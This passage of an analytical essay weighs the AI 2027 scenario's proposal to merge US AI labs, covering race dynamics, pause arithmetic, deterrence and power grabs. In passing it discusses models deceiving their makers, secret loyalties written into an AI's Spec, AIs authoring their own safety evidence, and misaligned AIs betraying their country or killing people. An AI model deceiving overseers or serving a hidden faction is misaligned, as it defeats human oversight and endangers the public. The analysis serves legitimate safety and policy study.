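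Even if Alexander is right, a clear leader would emerge only once takeoff was under way, when there would be the least time to merge. A government that acted earlier would have more time but might choose the wrong lab. It could partly correct the mistake by giving the merged project whichever model turned out best. But the chosen lab's engineers would then have to work with a model they hadn't built, which would remove much of the advantage of building the merger around an existing company.

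Eli Lifland now expects a close race. He said on AXRP in August 2026 that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, mostly because it had started using large amounts of compute before the others. The race had become closer by the time they published, but changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting the whole story. He thinks they could have foreseen this if they had realized that compute would be spread among several companies. He didn't say how many he expects to stay competitive.

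Lifland also thinks the government could settle a close race without merging companies. If officials used one company's AI all the time and generally did what its chief executive wanted, that company could probably crush competitors whose models were almost as good. The president would not have to name a winner in advance, though the favored company would not get the others' chips quickly.

### What near-equal labs would take with them

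Closing a lab that is nine months behind the leader loses little research, because the leader has already made most of the discoveries the trailing lab is about to make. But a lab that is level with the leader, or ahead in some areas, may be working on something the leader has missed.

Suppose five labs each pursue a different idea, and each idea has a 30% chance of producing the next important advance within six months. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one lab succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A merged lab that put everything into one idea might raise that idea's chance to 50%, but this is still well below 83%. It could instead keep all five ideas going and move chips to whichever looked best, which separate labs can't do. The five teams would also stop unknowingly repeating each other's secret experiments. A well-run merger could therefore produce more new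 ideas than the separate labs, but its leaders would have to keep funding research they expected to fail.

If a single merged project neglected an area such as AI coding, no other American lab could make up for it. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines by August 2026, and three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the company had not given AI coding enough priority. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that significantly advanced the state of the art, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google's delay did not hold up the whole country because other labs had made different choices.

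Automating research doesn't remove this risk and may increase it, because hundreds of thousands of copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Five labs with five separately trained models would have more variety among both their AI and human researchers. OpenBrain could preserve some of that variety by running its competitors' models alongside its own, but in the story it takes their chips and the government shuts down their AI projects.

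OpenBrain gains a wider range of ideas in alignment research. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the outside specialists who join the company reduce groupthink and add expertise. This is plausible, since a small team that has worked together for years may stop questioning its assumptions. But the first of these specialists arrive before the merger, so OpenBrain evidently didn't need its competitors' data centers to get them.

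Separate labs can also check one another's claims. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's best model is often months ahead of any model the public has seen, a gap Lifland expects to be smaller in a close race. Outsiders learn that Agent-4 may be deceiving its makers only because someone leaks a memo. A competitor with an equally capable model could repeat OpenBrain's safety tests on its own system and announce that they didn't work. After a merger, most of the people able to do this would work for OpenBrain.

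Merging would also weaken commercial pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. With illustrative numbers, three racing labs get through takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on how much they devote to research. Adding labs makes each one race harder, provided that the total danger at a given level of research effort doesn't depend on how many labs there are.

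By that reasoning, closing five American competitors would remove much of OpenBrain's reason to hurry. Someone who wants a slower takeoff would count that as a benefit, but it works against a merger meant to speed up research, because the merged company could have 2.5 times the chips and use them less urgently. In the winter of 2027, though, DeepCent would still be close behind, so OpenBrain would probably keep up its pace. The loss of pressure would matter more if the government merged its labs years before a foreign rival came close.

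## Whether a merged project can afford to slow down

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is about three weeks ahead of DeepCent by February 2028, three months after the merger, judged only by the quality of their AI systems. The president then uses that lead to race for a decisive victory. This is weak support for premise 5, that a merger produces a lead the merged developer can use to make its AI safe. An earlier or larger merger might produce a longer lead, but that would also give China more reason to attack and give more power to whoever ran the project.

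### From fewer labs to a pause

A merger leads to a pause only if closing labs reduces the pressure to race at home and the merged developer pulls further ahead of its foreign rivals. That lead must also be long enough for useful safety work, and the project's leaders must choose to use it for that.

Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, examines most of these steps in its research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It agrees that a single project would have no domestic competitor to beat, but suspects that this would only modestly reduce the pressure to race. Teams inside the project might race each other, and regulation could slow a race between labs without merging them. A merger would also remove some good effects of competition. For example, labs publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors.

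Pooling compute should widen the American lead, and Forethought points out that a faster American project could therefore race less, because it would have room to slow down later. But China might merge its own labs in response or blockade Taiwan, and bureaucracy could slow the American project. In *AI 2027*, China has already merged its labs, so the American merger can't provoke it to do so. In reality it might, and the American lead would then shrink even if both countries sped up equally. If China is six months behind and the mergers double both countries' pace, China needs only three months to reach the present American position, so the lead is halved.

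The leaders' willingness to pause is even less certain. Forethought argues that a government that merged its labs to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. *AI 2027* fits this argument. The committee's one vote to slow down comes in October, before the merger, when OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute. In February 2028, the merged company's AI, Safer-3, gives the president three options: hold back and let China overtake, race hard, or make a deal that includes a slower pace. He chooses to race. In April, some researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4 because AI systems wrote most of the evidence that it is safe. OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

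In the race ending, the president also refuses a pause, this time because he thinks he is winning. Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently find it believable that he would refuse with either a comfortable or a narrow lead. If they are right, a longer lead alone won't produce a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project should, from the start, plan for what happens after AGI and keep the option of giving up the race if safe development looks impossible. A committee formed during an emergency will not have had time to do either.

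### What three weeks would buy

If OpenBrain and DeepCent start level and OpenBrain advances *s* times as fast for *t* months, it ends *t*(*s* − 1) months ahead. In February 2028, the speed multipliers are 200 for OpenBrain and 150 for DeepCent, so *s* is 1.33, and two months at that pace give a lead of 0.7 months, or 20 days. This estimate is too high, because OpenBrain's speed advantage builds up gradually after December. If the advantage rose steadily from zero, the lead would be about ten days.

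American cyberattacks also slow China by 25% in December and 40% by February. The table compares the two advantages, using the February figures throughout.

| OpenBrain's advantage | Pace relative to DeepCent | Lead after two months | Time to build a six-month lead | Share of its pace it could give up without falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher multiplier only | 1.33 | 0.7 months | 18 months | 25% |
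| Cyberattacks only | 1.67 | 1.3 months | 9 months | 40% |
| Both | 2.22 | 2.4 months | 5 months | 55% |

On these numbers, sabotage contributes more to the lead than the better AI does. The last row may count the attacks twice, since Kokotajlo and colleagues don't make clear whether DeepCent's multiplier of 150 already includes the damage. They also say that security measures slow both projects, DeepCent more than OpenBrain. The merger helps make the attacks possible, because OpenBrain needs chips to run the AI agents that plan them. But a government could attack DeepCent without merging any labs, and because the scenario combines the two, it doesn't show what pooled compute achieves by itself.

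A 20-day halt leaves very little time for safety work. In the story, hundreds of alignment researchers take about a month to get from Safer-1 to Safer-2, trying many ways of training the model and reading its reasoning to see what goals it has learned. Another round of this work would take longer than the halt.

AIs doing research would get more done in the same period. In February OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Safer-3 at 75 times human speed, so each copy could do about four years of thinking in 20 days. But Kokotajlo and colleagues keep people in the process because they don't fully trust the AIs. Those people would still have only 20 days to read the experiment reports, argue about them and decide whether the evidence is good enough.

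OpenBrain might do better to keep going and continuously devote part of its advantage to safety. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest raising the share of compute for alignment training from 1% to about 40%. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a developer that diverts 40% of its chips from other research keeps about 77% of its pace. OpenBrain, which starts at 1.33 times DeepCent's pace, would then stay barely ahead. If research speed depends somewhat more strongly on compute, as the AI Futures Project's newer model implies, OpenBrain would fall behind.

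### How a rival might respond

After the American merger in *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider war if they can't get both countries to slow down. They were already preparing to invade Taiwan.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which Kokotajlo and colleagues cite at this point, applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI. It describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which a state that sees a rival approaching dominance through AI can threaten to disable the rival's project. The state might begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. If each side knows the other can do this, neither should try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not calling for attacks.

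A forced merger would be provocative under MAIM. A president could hardly close five famous companies in secret, and a rival could reasonably read the order as a bid for dominance. The merger would not make American chips much easier to bomb, because they would stay in data centers around the country, whereas China is more exposed to a single strike because 60% of its compute is at Tianwan. But the merger would make sabotage more rewarding, because every American site running OpenBrain's model would depend on the same software and the same few leaders.

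*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether this kind of deterrence would last. Better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage nearly impossible. A state could then stop its rival only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI 2027* describes a similar situation. By December 2027 neither side can do decisive damage with cyberattacks, and over the following months the balance shifts in the Americans' favor. China resorts to vague threats of war, including nuclear war.

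Experts also disagree about whether a slower pace would calm a rival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes both views. Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge each other, so faster development could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that haste is already making developers cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. Kreps's argument counts against a merged project pausing quietly, because China would see the pooled chips but couldn't know they were being used for safety work.

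#### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make: the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and other states know this. If both are true, a nearly finished American project threatens China's survival, because the United States might soon be able to stop Chinese nuclear weapons from reaching their targets. China might then prefer a limited attack on data centers or chip factories to waiting.

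Under the same assumptions, losing control of the AI is more dangerous. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it, and a sudden leap in ability would leave little time to work out how to control it.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and recruitment would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could still win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. This is a serious problem for premise 5, because a merged project needs a clear lead before it can pause, and China might go to war to prevent that lead.

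They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9.

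The figures are only illustrative, and a merger could change them. If pooling compute raised a country's chance of winning enough to make racing alone worth 9 instead of 2, the country would hold back only if it thought the other side was more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone was worth more than 10, it would race whatever the other side did. A merger can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if the government orders the merger only as a precaution.

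Another of their examples can be turned into an argument for merging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. But if a merger gave the United States a large enough lead to bring the risk from China during a pause below 10%, it would do better to wait. This argument holds only if the merger doesn't also make China more likely to attack.

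#### Whether a rival could measure the merger

A supporter of merging could reply that rivals would struggle to verify how much compute OpenBrain had gained. Satellite images can show where data centers are but not whose model is running inside them, so the Chinese government might not know whether OpenBrain had 35% of the world's compute or 50%. This uncertainty could delay an attack, but frightened officials might just as easily assume the higher figure.

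Uncertainty would also make it harder to agree on a slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss several ways two countries could check on each other, including inspectors who confirm that chips are switched off and tamper-resistant devices that report what chips are doing. They expect each side to hide some chips anyway, but think this would be tolerable in the short run because a hidden site with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast.

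The hidden site would make less than three weeks of progress in a year-long pause only if research speed is proportional to compute. If speed grows with the square root of compute, the site would work about 22% as fast and make nearly three months of progress. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites.

Fear of retaliation might also stop China from attacking, since a strike on American data centers could lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman agree that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence, but they think its leaders might expect to keep a small strike from escalating. They cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly started military conflicts. In *AI 2027*, China never attacks. Its restraint is plausible, but relying on it in a merger plan is a large risk to take for a lead of a few weeks.

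### Forethought's verdict on a single project

Forethought's best guess is that merging Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought calls this guess "very uncertain" and says readers shouldn't be very confident that a merger would be good.

Forethought lists several ways this guess could be wrong. One is that only a single project might be able to keep its models secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks before its defenses were ready. Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive. That matters for premise 5 because a pause would depend on the lead over China. Forethought thinks the government could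 instead require strong security at several labs, but a thief would need only one badly protected lab with a leading model.

The verdict also depends on how likely an AI disaster is. The Forethought paper puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is much more likely might accept a greater danger of dictatorship for even a small gain in safety. The paper also lists other possibilities that could change the verdict, including that China lacks the chips to respond to a merger and that attempts to regulate several racing labs fail.

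Forethought thinks that how well a government designs its arrangements matters more than how many projects there are. One suggestion is a central project that does only the basic training and safety testing, then shares models close to its best with private companies. Another is to keep the labs separate but require a central body's approval before they train a much more capable model. Such a body could order a nationwide pause without moving any chips. This would address the fear that one American lab will carry on while the others stop, though it would not widen the lead over China.

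Forethought also proposes limits on how far one lab can get ahead of its domestic competitors. The leader might have to sell them the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3.5 a year and the leader's compute grows by a factor of 3.4, competitors would be about eleven months behind. If algorithmic progress were 20 times faster, they would be only about a month behind.

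### Power inside the merged project

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the danger of a power grab at length. In their scenario, some of the merged project's leaders fantasize in November 2027 about taking over the world, and each can present it as self-defense. An executive tells himself that he must act before the president makes the AIs loyal to the president personally, while the president tells himself that nobody voted for the chief executive. These suspicions give them a reason to hurry, so a merger can start a new race among the people it was supposed to give time to slow down.

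A small group could secretly change the Spec so that the AIs obeyed that group while appearing to serve everyone. Those AIs would then build the same loyalty into the models they designed. Once AI controlled enough drones and robots, the group could stage a coup without persuading any soldiers to join it. The group could also keep the best political advice from its opponents, or give them bad advice. A chief executive whose orders the AIs already followed could tell them to make the next model loyal to him, which might not be illegal.

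Nobody tries this in the story, because some of the leaders have scruples and others fear betrayal by their allies or by the AIs. A secret loyalty would also be hard to hide in Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. But people can't fully follow Safer-3, which arrives three months later, so they have to rely on older models to check it.

The Oversight Committee has its own safeguards. Its members approve every change to the Spec, see records of each other's use of the models, and give the committee's formal orders priority over those of any single leader. The Spec also prohibits the AIs from helping with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties equal access to Safer-3, partly on principle and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press.

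These rules protect the members from each other much better than they protect the public from the committee. If all the members agreed to keep power, the rules wouldn't stop them. Officials who owe their jobs to the president may not be independent of him. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the arrangement can't last. They think the committee must eventually either hand its power to democratic institutions or use it to end democracy, perhaps after purging some members, and they find both outcomes plausible.

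Forethought doubts that rules of this kind would hold, because it is unclear what would stop a hugely powerful project from ignoring them. A company with competitors has to sell good AI to the public or lose business, but a monopoly can change its policy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that in a fast takeoff, the first project to build AGI would decide what happened next, including whether to give power back.

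Katzke and Futerman want AI that puts constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. Kokotajlo and colleagues propose something similar, such as training military AI to stay out of constitutional disputes. Hastings-Woodhouse would add an internal audit team, advance plans for responding to a power grab inside the project, and a way for worried employees to stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. These safeguards take time to build and test, so a project that merges in a month is unlikely to have them.

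### Whether the trailing side can defend itself

The case for a long lead assumes that whoever falls behind will be helpless. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though medicine in the same scenario can cure cancer and aging by 2029.

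His main example is the ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. He estimates that better air filtering could cut transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He also thinks AI will help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because developers will be able to find bugs in their software before releasing it. And people could use their own AI assistants to resist manipulation by a stronger system. Even imperfect defenses might deter an attacker if there were a good chance that the attack would partly fail.

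Buterin supports premise 5's aim of slowing down superintelligence, but he objects to reaching it by making one developer dominant. He argues that defense becomes unrealistic when one side is far ahead, and a merger is meant to create such a lead. If the leader's AI turned out to be misaligned, no one would be strong enough to resist it.

Gatlen also thinks a weaker AI could remain dangerous to a stronger one. For instance, DeepCent's model might persuade China to bomb American data centers or convince the world to shut both systems down. He gives about a 70% chance that it could force the stronger American AI to bargain, though he calls this estimate an intuition.

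Buterin admits that many of his defenses would be hard to install on a short timeline. In *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts about a year, and fitting air filters in most of the world's buildings would take longer than that unless robots did it. His argument is stronger if takeoff is slow, and a merger also shortens a slow takeoff by a smaller proportion.

Buterin's argument also depends on the second-best AI being on humanity's side. In both endings of *AI 2027*, DeepCent's model is misaligned and willing to betray China. More developers also mean more chances for someone to build a dangerous system. If each of six labs had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 47%, compared with 10% for a single lab. But labs that copy each other's methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which makes 47% too high. And the comparison favors a merger only if one dangerous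 system is enough to cause a catastrophe, which Buterin thinks good defenses could prevent.
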